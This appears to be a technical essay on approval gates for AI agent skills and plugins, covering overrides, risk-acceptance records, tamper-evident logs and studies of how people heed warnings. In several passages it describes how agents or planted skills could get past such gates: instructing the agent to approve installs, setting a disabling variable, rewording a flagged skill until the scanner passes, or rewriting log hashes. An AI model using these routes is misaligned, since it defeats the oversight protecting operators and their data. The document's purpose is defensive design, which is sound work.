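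The gate lets publishers exempt some files from the scan but gives users no exemption, when it should put users first. A skill may include a file that lists other files for the scanner to ignore, although it cannot exempt SKILL.md. The list is meant for files that are not part of the installed skill, such as release notes. Unless the installer leaves out the ignored files, a publisher could use the list to hide a harmful script.

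Even when `--force` works, it may apply to different files from the ones the user reviewed. MolTrust found that Hermes deletes its copy of a skill after blocking it, so a second attempt presumably downloads the skill again. If the publisher has changed the skill in the meantime, `--force` also accepts any new "caution" findings.

### Whether overrides should exist

Metere's guideline G10 forbids the runtime from offering any build flag, environment variable, programming interface or operator override that disables the approval gate, the audit log, the network guard, the classification check or the lock on trusted signers. Metere justifies this only briefly, as a way to limit failures caused by pressure on the operator.

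Override switches tend to stay on, because the person who turned one on to meet a deadline moves on to other work. Attackers can use them too. If an environment variable turns off the gate, a malicious skill can disable it by getting the agent to set that variable. Such switches are easily introduced. The March release of Hermes, which stopped `--force` from overriding dangerous verdicts, also added a flag that bypasses all approval prompts.

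Long takes the other side, arguing that every refusal needs a documented way to allow the component, with a log of each decision. The scanner correctly found that the plugin starts other programs, but it could not determine whether a program was a coding assistant or malware. A user who had read the code had no approved way to act on what they knew. Long argues that people in this position give up or find worse workarounds.

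Long does not measure how often people bypass a gate. In the earlier example, though, a restricted installation was a better choice than refusal if more than 4 percent of refusals led to a private installation. The folder in Hermes also shows that bypassing a gate can take little effort.

Long's rule is still too broad. If a download does not match its recorded hash, the user needs the right files, and an override would only let them install the wrong ones. If a skill has sent a decoy password to a stranger, reading its code is unlikely to reveal an innocent explanation. Refusals like these can be final without blocking anyone who has a good reason to override them.

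### One component or the whole gate

Metere and Long disagree less than it first appears, because a general switch and a decision about one component do different things. Let *G*(*x*) be the gate's decision on component *x*. A general switch replaces it with

*G*′(*x*) = allow, for every *x*

whereas an override for the component with hash *h* gives

*G*<sub>h</sub>(*x*) = allow if hash(*x*) = *h*, and *G*(*x*) otherwise

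The override allows one component that the gate refused, whereas the switch allows every component the gate would have refused, including those that attackers haven't written yet. After an override, the gate still checks the next component, the log still records what happens, and other guards still monitor the approved component while it runs.

The earlier figures give an idea of the difference. On the safer registries, about 6.5 percent of the components flagged by the test were malicious. An operator who leaves a switch on through 20 such refusals, and installs all 20 components, has a

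1 − (1 − 0.065)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 74 percent

chance of installing at least one malicious component. For a single override, the chance is 6.5 percent even if nobody looks at the component first.

Metere's own design allows the narrower kind of decision. Under guideline G11, the operator, or a process the operator has authorised, can give one skill a higher verification level before the agent starts. An operator who has read a stranger's skill can therefore have an accepted signer sign it at the DECLARED level. The agent can then take the declared actions without asking, while the gate stays on and every other skill keeps its level.

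G10 forbids turning the gate off, but an operator can still leave it on and write a policy that approves everything. Such a policy suited Metere's main experiment, which tested the log, but in ordinary use it would protect people no better than turning the gate off. A rule against bypasses should therefore also limit how much any one exception can cover.

### Choosing the rules for an override

#### Who decides

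The person who wants a component gets most of the benefit, but colleagues and customers whose data the agent can read may bear the loss. Whoever is responsible for that data should therefore decide whether to override a refusal. An employee can decide alone if the agent handles only their own files.

OpenClaw's October design can support this division. The person installing a plugin may acknowledge a warning but not a block. Whoever controls the install policy can still change it to allow that particular request, so an organisation can override a block that its employee cannot. On a personal computer, the installer and the person who controls the policy are usually the same, so the division adds a pause but no independent judgment.

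The agent must not be able to override the gate. Otherwise, a skill could contain instructions to install a second skill and acknowledge the warning. Asking the user to type the plugin's name does not prevent this, because a program that controls a terminal can type it too. Metere's solution is to keep the approval policy in a file that the model cannot reach. An operator could also require approval from a separate account or device for which the agent has no password.

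An agent can also get past a check by trial and error. When Hermes's optional scan finds something dangerous in a skill the agent has written, the agent receives an error and may try again without the flagged content. This helps if the agent made an innocent mistake, but an agent following a planted instruction may reword the skill until the scanner no longer flags it. After the scan flags a skill as dangerous, a person should see both the flagged version and the revised one.

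#### Which findings are final

A finding should be final if nothing a reviewer could learn about the component would make the installation reasonable. That covers files that do not match their hash, known malware and theft observed in a test. A check that failed to run should also stop the installation, but the remedy is to run it again.

Findings about what a component *can* do, such as starting programs or reading a key, should be open to an override because many legitimate components do the same. Severity labels are a poor way to decide which findings can be overridden. For example, Hermes's critical patterns include both code that opens a connection for a remote attacker and code that reads an API key, which is ordinary behavior.

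#### What the override covers

The override should apply only to one hash and the findings the person saw. If the publisher releases a new version, the gate should check it as usual and show the reviewer what has changed since the approved version. Approving every future version would give the publisher a standing exception, which is risky, as the TanStack incident showed.

Commands that approve changes in bulk undermine this. If an operator has turned on Hermes's approval setting for agent-written skills, the user can compare the old and new text of each skill, but can also approve `all` of them with one command. Bulk approval is convenient after a long session, but that is also when a harmful change is easiest to overlook.

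#### A second approver

If each reviewer wrongly approves 20 percent of harmful components, two reviewers who judge independently would both approve 4 percent. If the second just trusts the first, the figure stays at 20 percent. The second reviewer should therefore review the component before learning what the first decided.

Requiring a second person doubles the work, so it makes sense only for components that can take irreversible actions or read other people's data. OpenClaw's `--no-enable` option makes this simple for a new plugin. One person installs the plugin without enabling it, and another reviews and enables it. OpenClaw does not enforce this division, so the operator has to keep the first person from also enabling the plugin.

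#### An expiry date

The reasons for an override become outdated. The publisher may fix the problem, an approved alternative may appear, or the project that needed the component may end. An expiry date makes somebody ask whether the component is still worth the risk. The gate should disable the component on that date, because people can ignore a reminder indefinitely.

Metere's manifest has no field for an expiry date, and his loader rejects unknown fields. A developer who wants expiring approvals would have to change the format or keep the dates in a separate list that the runtime checks at startup.

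#### Restrictions in exchange

An operator can make restrictions a condition of the override. To see how much difference this makes, take the earlier example, in which a malicious component costs $500,000 with normal access and $20,000 with restricted access. The component saves $600 a year, or $480 after the cost of the restrictions. The test has now flagged it, so on the safer registries the chance that it is malicious is 6.5 percent. The expected losses are about

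0.065 × $500,000 ≈ $32,600

for a normal installation and

0.065 × $20,000 ≈ $1,300

for a restricted one, using the unrounded probability. Both exceed the benefit, so the operator should not override the refusal on the existing evidence, even with restrictions.

A review may supply new evidence. If *B* is the benefit and *L* the loss, the override breaks even when the chance of malice has fallen to

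*t* = *B*/*L*

To get there from a chance *p*, the review has to divide the odds of malice by

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*t*/(1 − *t*)]

To justify an override, a review must divide the odds by about 58 for a normal installation but by less than 3 for a restricted one. A reviewer who finds a convincing reason for the flagged behaviour in half an hour could plausibly divide the odds by 3, but dividing them by 58 would take something close to proof. Restrictions therefore make an override possible in many cases where the reviewer is fairly confident but not certain.

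Restrictions do not justify overriding every refusal. On ClawHub during ClawHavoc, 86 percent of flagged components were malicious. Even with restrictions, a review would have to reduce the odds that a flagged component is malicious by a factor of about 240 to justify an override, so the operator would do better to find another component.

### Emergency deployment

Google's Binary Authorization checks container images before they run on Google's cloud and allows emergency overrides. A company can require, for example, a signed statement that an image has passed its tests. If the policy blocks an urgent repair, an engineer can add a "break-glass" label to the deployment request. The image then runs anyway, and Google's audit log records the event. On Cloud Run, one of Google's services for running containers, the engineer supplies a written justification in the command.

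The label affects one deployment and leaves the policy in force for others, so it is not the kind of general switch that worries Metere. But it goes further than an acknowledgement in OpenClaw, because it overrides a block as well as a warning. The label is part of the request, so anyone who can deploy an image can use the label to override a block unless the company restricts its use separately.

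Overriding a refusal makes more sense for Google's customers than for someone installing an agent component. The image blocked is often the customer's own code, and the customer's website may be down until the repair is deployed. A stranger's plugin is riskier, and people can usually work without it for a day. If an installed component turns out to be dangerous, the fastest safe response is normally to disable it, which requires no override.

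The exception is a security fix for an essential component while the scanner is down. An administrator could then install the fixed version for a few hours, with no more access than the old version had. When the scanner works again, the gate should scan the fixed version. If it fails the scan, the gate should disable it and the operator should replace every password and key it could read.

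## Recording who accepted the risk and whether they understood it

When someone overrides a refusal, the operator should record who accepted which risk, for which version of the component, why, and when the acceptance expires.

A log entry is not enough to establish who accepted the risk or whether they understood it. If a setup script includes OpenClaw's flag for acknowledging policy warnings, the log can record that a plugin was installed despite a warning, even though nobody read the warning. A click on "Install anyway" is slightly better evidence because a person was probably at the machine, but that person may not have had the authority to decide or known what the plugin could do.

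A component remains unverified after someone accepts its risk, and the acceptance doesn't make it safer or transfer liability. A manager who accepts the risk of a skill that handles tax forms decides for the company, but the customers whose forms the skill can read have not agreed to that risk.

### NIST's authorizing official

US federal agencies have a formal procedure for accepting the risks of a computer system. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, which the US standards agency NIST published in December 2018, gives the decision to one named person. A glossary entry, NIST's *authorizing official*, defines this person as someone with the authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. In outline, the procedure works like this:

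1. Assessors test the system's security and report its deficiencies.
2. The authorizing official decides which deficiencies staff have to fix first. After a fix, the assessors test again and add their new findings, but leave the original results unchanged.
3. The official reviews the reports and plans, consults whoever oversees risk across the whole organisation, and then authorises or refuses the system.
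4. An authorisation comes with terms, conditions and normally an expiry date. The person who runs the system has to acknowledge the terms and carry them out.
5. Accepted deficiencies stay in the reports, and staff watch for changes that would make them more serious. The official keeps checking that people are following the terms.

The official can take advice from anyone but cannot delegate accepting the risk. This prevents the decision from passing to a more junior employee who wants the system and would not have to answer for any damage. The official can replace the expiry date with regular reviews, but only if monitoring is good enough to support them.

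NIST also wants officials to report their decisions to senior staff, who can then see the risks together. For agent components, this would reveal the combined risk that individual approvals hide. Twenty plugins from a dangerous registry may each look acceptable, yet together carry a 30 percent chance that at least one is malicious.

The framework's advice on outside providers also applies well to skills written by strangers. It warns that an organisation may have little control over a provider, the software may change rapidly, and ordinary testing may not be feasible. An organisation that cannot trust a provider enough can add its own safeguards, accept more risk, find a more trustworthy provider or do without the service. An operator whose gate has refused a skill has much the same options.

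The framework is less suited to the scale of individual components, because it is used to authorise whole systems. A company with 40 skills cannot send every update to an executive. The executive can instead authorise the agent as a system, on conditions such as "no component may have both network access and customers' data". Staff can then install anything that meets the conditions, and only exceptions go back to the executive. Staff are applying a decision the executive has already made, so the executive has not delegated the acceptance of a new risk.

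### An example record

Suppose an accounting firm wants a skill for filling in tax forms, and its gate has refused the skill because a bundled script starts another program. The firm overrides the refusal and stores this invented record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Skill `tax-form-filler`, version 1.4.2, from ClawHub, with the full hash of its folder |
| Finding | "`fill.py` starts another program", with a saved copy of the scanner's report |
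| Evidence seen | Jon Park of IT read every file. In 40 sandbox runs with Claude Sonnet 5, a monitor recorded no attempt to send data out. Nobody tested forms with attachments or other models |
| Reason | The script starts the PDF program that the firm already uses. The skill saves about ten hours a year, and no approved skill does the same job |
| Person and authority | Maria Lind, head of client services, who is responsible for clients' tax forms. Sam Reed, an accountant, made the request |
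| Restrictions | The skill runs in a container with no network access or stored keys, and works on copies of the forms |
| Dates | Accepted October 5, 2026. The gate disables the skill on January 5, 2027 |
| Conditions for withdrawal | An attempt to use the network, a security advisory about the skill, or any change to its files, model or restrictions |

These fields are useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a security company reports in December that version 1.4.2 uploads every form it fills in.

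The hash lets an administrator search every machine for the exact files. The advisory meets one of the conditions for withdrawal, so whoever is on duty can disable the skill without waiting for Lind.

The restrictions help the firm work out what data was exposed. The container had no network access, so the uploads probably failed. The administrator still has to confirm that the restrictions were in force, but the firm doesn't have to assume that every client's data was uploaded.

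Investigators can then ask how the firm missed the attack. The finding had nothing to do with uploads, so the gate refused the skill for the wrong reason. The evidence field shows that nobody tested forms with attachments, which might be the only ones that trigger the upload. Forty clean runs are also weak evidence, since they are consistent with a harm rate of up to about 7 percent. Without this field, people would have to reconstruct from memory what Lind knew, after they had already learned about the attack.

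The other fields are useful even if nobody reports an attack. If Lind leaves the firm, her successor can list everything she accepted and decide what to keep. Once an approved alternative exists, the successor can see from the stated reason that the skill is no longer needed. If everyone forgets about the skill, it stops working in January.

The record should contain the scanner's report itself, not just a link, because registries update their audits. It should also list what nobody tested, because people tend to list the checks they did, and a reader may mistake a short list for a complete one.

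### Making later changes visible

After an incident, someone may want to change the record. An employee could add a restriction that never existed, or replace Lind's name with a colleague's. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such edits, though it doesn't prevent them.

Metere proposes a log of this kind for an agent's irreversible actions. Suppose an agent wants to delete `draft.pdf`. The runtime writes three records with the same request number:

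1. The request contains the operation, its target and the agent's stated reasoning.
2. The decision contains "approve" or "deny" and identifies the broker (the person or policy) that made it.
3. The result shows that the deletion succeeded or that an error occurred.

The shared number makes gaps easy to find. A result without a decision suggests that something bypassed the gate, and an approval without a result suggests that the runtime crashed or failed to record what happened.

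Each record also carries a hash that depends on the record before it. One common way of computing it is

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>i</sub>)

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the content of record *i*, ‖ joins two pieces of data and *H* is a hash function. If someone changes "deny" to "approve" in record 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the one that went into record 3. Anyone who can read the log can repeat the calculation and find the mismatch.

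A person with full control of the storage could get around this by editing record 2 and recomputing every later hash. They could also delete the last few records, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. Metere's design does not cover attackers who have taken over the log's storage. An operator can partly reduce this risk by regularly copying the latest hash to a place that the log's administrator cannot change, such as another department's server. An edit to anything before the last copy would then produce a hash that does not match the copy.

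Even an unaltered log can make it look as if a person approved an action when nobody did. When a skill has the DECLARED level, the broker approves its declared actions automatically, and the log contains an approval for each one. A reader has to check who or what the broker was before concluding that a person agreed. The agent supplies the reasoning in the request, and Metere does not require a reason from the approver.

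These records therefore cannot replace an acceptance. But the operator can add the acceptance to the same chain and include its number in the record of every later action by that component. An investigator could then trace a deleted file to the person who allowed the component.

### Bouzoukas's four questions

Bouzoukas illustrates the need for such records with a finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails. Someone installs an extension that is advertised to reconcile the invoices and requests broad access to email and files. A week later, a supplier calls because the extension has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can show which extension ran or what it sent, and the marketplace cannot confirm who published it or whether disabling it stops it.

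Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace is not ready to distribute such extensions at scale unless it can answer four questions from its own records:

- What ran?
- What access did it have at the time?
- What did it change?
- When was it stopped?

These are the right questions, but a marketplace often lacks the information to answer them. It has records of who published a skill, which versions it distributed and when it withdrew them. But the skill runs on the operator's machine, and many operators would not want to send a marketplace a list of the private files their agents open. The operator should therefore log what the skill does and what it accesses, and the marketplace should supply the version history and notify everyone affected when it withdraws a version.

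The first question is also harder to answer for a skill than for ordinary software. An operator can log when the agent opened SKILL.md and what it did afterwards, but not which of those actions the skill caused. The last question requires a test. After disabling an extension, an administrator should check that its programs have stopped and its access keys no longer work.

None of the four questions is about who accepted the risk or why. A marketplace or operator could answer all of them and still be unable to show that anyone with authority had made a decision.

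Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to publish the share of extensions that have verified publishers and clear access disclosures, and how long they typically take to stop or remove a harmful one. He concedes that marketplaces could game these figures, so independent reviewers should check samples of the underlying records. An operator can similarly track what share of the components it deployed by overriding a refusal have a complete record of risk acceptance, and how long it takes to disable one of these components.

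### Legal responsibility after acceptance

An internal acceptance is evidence of who made a decision and what they knew. Contracts and the country's law determine whether the company or an employee has to pay compensation, and a company cannot settle that by adding a sentence to an installation form. NIST's authorizing official is accountable within the agency for a decision, but that does not by itself make the official personally liable for damages.

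In a dispute, the accounting firm could use its record to show that it had the files reviewed, ran tests and withheld network access, but a client's lawyer could use the same record to show that the firm knew its gate had refused the skill. A company that kept no records for this reason would have trouble showing that it had taken any care, and would find an attack harder to contain.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, also requires manufacturers that sell products in the EU to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. This includes free and open-source components. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and deal with it in its own product. Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from December 11, 2027.

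The duties apply to a company that sells an agent with a third-party skill built in, but generally not to one that installs the skill only for its own staff. An acceptance record could help a manufacturer document its diligence, but a manager's signature does not replace that diligence.

### Whether people understand what they approve

A person's acceptance of a risk is informed if they could explain the finding, what the component can reach and what might go wrong. Research on agents' permission requests, browser warnings and medication alerts gives some idea of how often people meet that standard.

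#### Permission requests from agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

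The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting a mode in which a classifier reviews commands instead of the user. It reports that the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even with these caveats, 13.6 percent is far below adequate review.

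People also avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or turned off further requests about shell commands.

But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject many of these for being unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the figure doesn't measure how well people detect risk. It does suggest that they read a plan more closely than the fiftieth request to run a command. Overriding a refusal to install a component should feel more like approving a plan, if it happens rarely.

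#### Browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from the Firefox and Chrome browsers to study more than 25 million security warnings that appeared during people's normal browsing. They measured how often users continued to the website anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
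| The browser cannot confirm the site's identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

False alarms were very rare for the first two kinds of warning, so nearly everyone who continued was taking a real risk, and most people turned back. SSL warnings, by contrast, often appear because a harmless site has a faulty certificate. Someone who continues may have ignored the warning or, as Akhawe and Felt point out, may have correctly judged it to be a false alarm, and the click alone does not show which.

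Some users clearly thought about the warnings they overrode. About a fifth of those who continued past Firefox's SSL warning turned off the default option to remember the exception permanently. Chrome users also responded to the type of fault, continuing past 81.8 percent of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate.

Extra clicks did not seem to make people more careful. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84 percent of people who made the first two also made the third. The specific SSL error appeared only in the last dialog, where it made little difference to whether people continued. A gate should therefore show the finding before a person starts to override it, not in a final confirmation box. A typed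 acknowledgement may work better than a click, but given these results, it should be tested before anyone relies on it.

Technical skill did not guarantee caution either. Linux users continued past 34.8 percent of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, so it is not a general rule, but it is a reason not to assume that a company's developers need less supervision.

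#### Medication alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can usually override the alert and give a reason, so this is the closest of the three to a recorded acceptance of the risk.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from hospitals and clinics. Clinicians overrode 46.2 to 96.2 percent of alerts. Reviewers such as pharmacists and physicians checked samples of the overrides against patients' charts and medical guidelines, and judged 29.4 to 100 percent of them appropriate.

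Two of the studies show why the range is so wide. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 24,849 alerts about drug combinations in primary care. They picked the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and randomly selected eight overrides from each. Even in this group, 68.2 percent of the overrides (338 of 496) were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) looked at 300 overridden alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Only 29.4 percent of these overrides were appropriate, the lowest figure among the studies. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of whether people are making good decisions, and an operator has to examine the decisions for each kind of finding separately.

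Common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts included "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated this before", and some doctors left the reason blank. Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that the doctors knew of the potential harm or had monitored the patient. In one case, a doctor overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had taken it before without a reaction, and the patient then developed a rash.

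In one intensive-care study, there were 16.5 cases of definite or potential harm per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The overrides may not have caused all of the difference. The inappropriate ones may have involved sicker patients, and a reviewer who can see from the chart that a patient was harmed may judge the decision more severely.

#### How closely these decisions resemble an installation

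| Decision | What it has in common with overriding a refusal | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's command | The same kinds of users and software, and real power to do damage | Requests arrive many times a day, and each covers one command |
| Continuing past a browser warning | A stranger's content may be malicious, and the warning may be wrong | The visit is usually short, nobody has to give a reason, and the data are from 2013 |
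| Overriding a medication alert | A professional accepts a risk to somebody else and may record a reason | Doctors know their patients and the drugs, and nobody designed the drug to deceive them |

Someone installing a component probably has more time than someone answering a permission request, which should help. But they know much less about the component than a doctor knows about a common drug, and a hostile publisher can write a description that supplies a plausible reason for the override. None of these percentages apply directly to installations, but the hospital studies give good grounds for not treating a written reason as proof that the writer understood the risk.

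### Whether recording an acceptance reduces risk

A record could reduce risk by making people think before they approve, or by letting others find and correct bad decisions later, but it could also only identify someone to blame.

Having to write down a reason might make a person reconsider, but the evidence for this is weak so far. People can enter stock phrases such as "will monitor" without thinking. All 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed were observational, so they cannot show whether patients would have suffered more harm if doctors had not been asked for a reason. The browser results suggest that extra steps alone do little.

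Later review is better supported. The hospital studies show that trained reviewers can judge past overrides and usually agree, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.97. If nearly all overrides of an alert are appropriate, the alert needs changing, and if many are not, the hospital may need to make it harder to override. An operator could treat its gate's findings the same way. This helps only if somebody reads the records, and finding bad decisions does not necessarily reduce harm.

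None of these studies measures blame, but if managers read acceptances only after an incident, approvers will learn to write phrases that protect themselves. Those phrases may resemble "physician aware", a reason doctors gave for overriding an allergy alert, which conveys nothing about the patient. Some employees may avoid the form by installing components privately.

Even a little avoidance can cancel the benefit. Take a component that would cause a loss *L* with normal access and *L*′ with restrictions. Suppose that filling in the form persuades people to drop a share *e* of the malicious components they would otherwise have installed with restrictions, but drives a share *s* of employees to install privately with full access. The form then reduces the expected loss only if

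*sL* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*)*L*′ < *L*′

which gives

*s* < *eL*′ / (*L* − (1 − *e*)*L*′)

With the earlier losses of $500,000 and $20,000, and a form that stops one malicious component in five, *s* has to stay below about 0.8 percent. The real limit is somewhat higher, because this calculation leaves out the benefit of containing an attack faster. Even so, it is a strong argument for a short form that takes only a few minutes. The gate already has the hash, the finding, the restrictions and the date, and can fill them in, so the person needs to supply only the reason and a sentence on the worst thing the component could do.

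That sentence is also a quick test of whether the approver understood the risk. If the finding is that a script starts other programs and the approver writes "it might fill in a form incorrectly", a reviewer can see the misunderstanding before anyone installs the component.

An operator can also test approvers the way Anthropic tested its participants, by occasionally sending them a harmless component with an invented but serious finding. The results are imprecise when there are few tests. Even if an approver refuses all ten such requests, the 95 percent upper bound on the share they would wrongly approve is about 26 percent.
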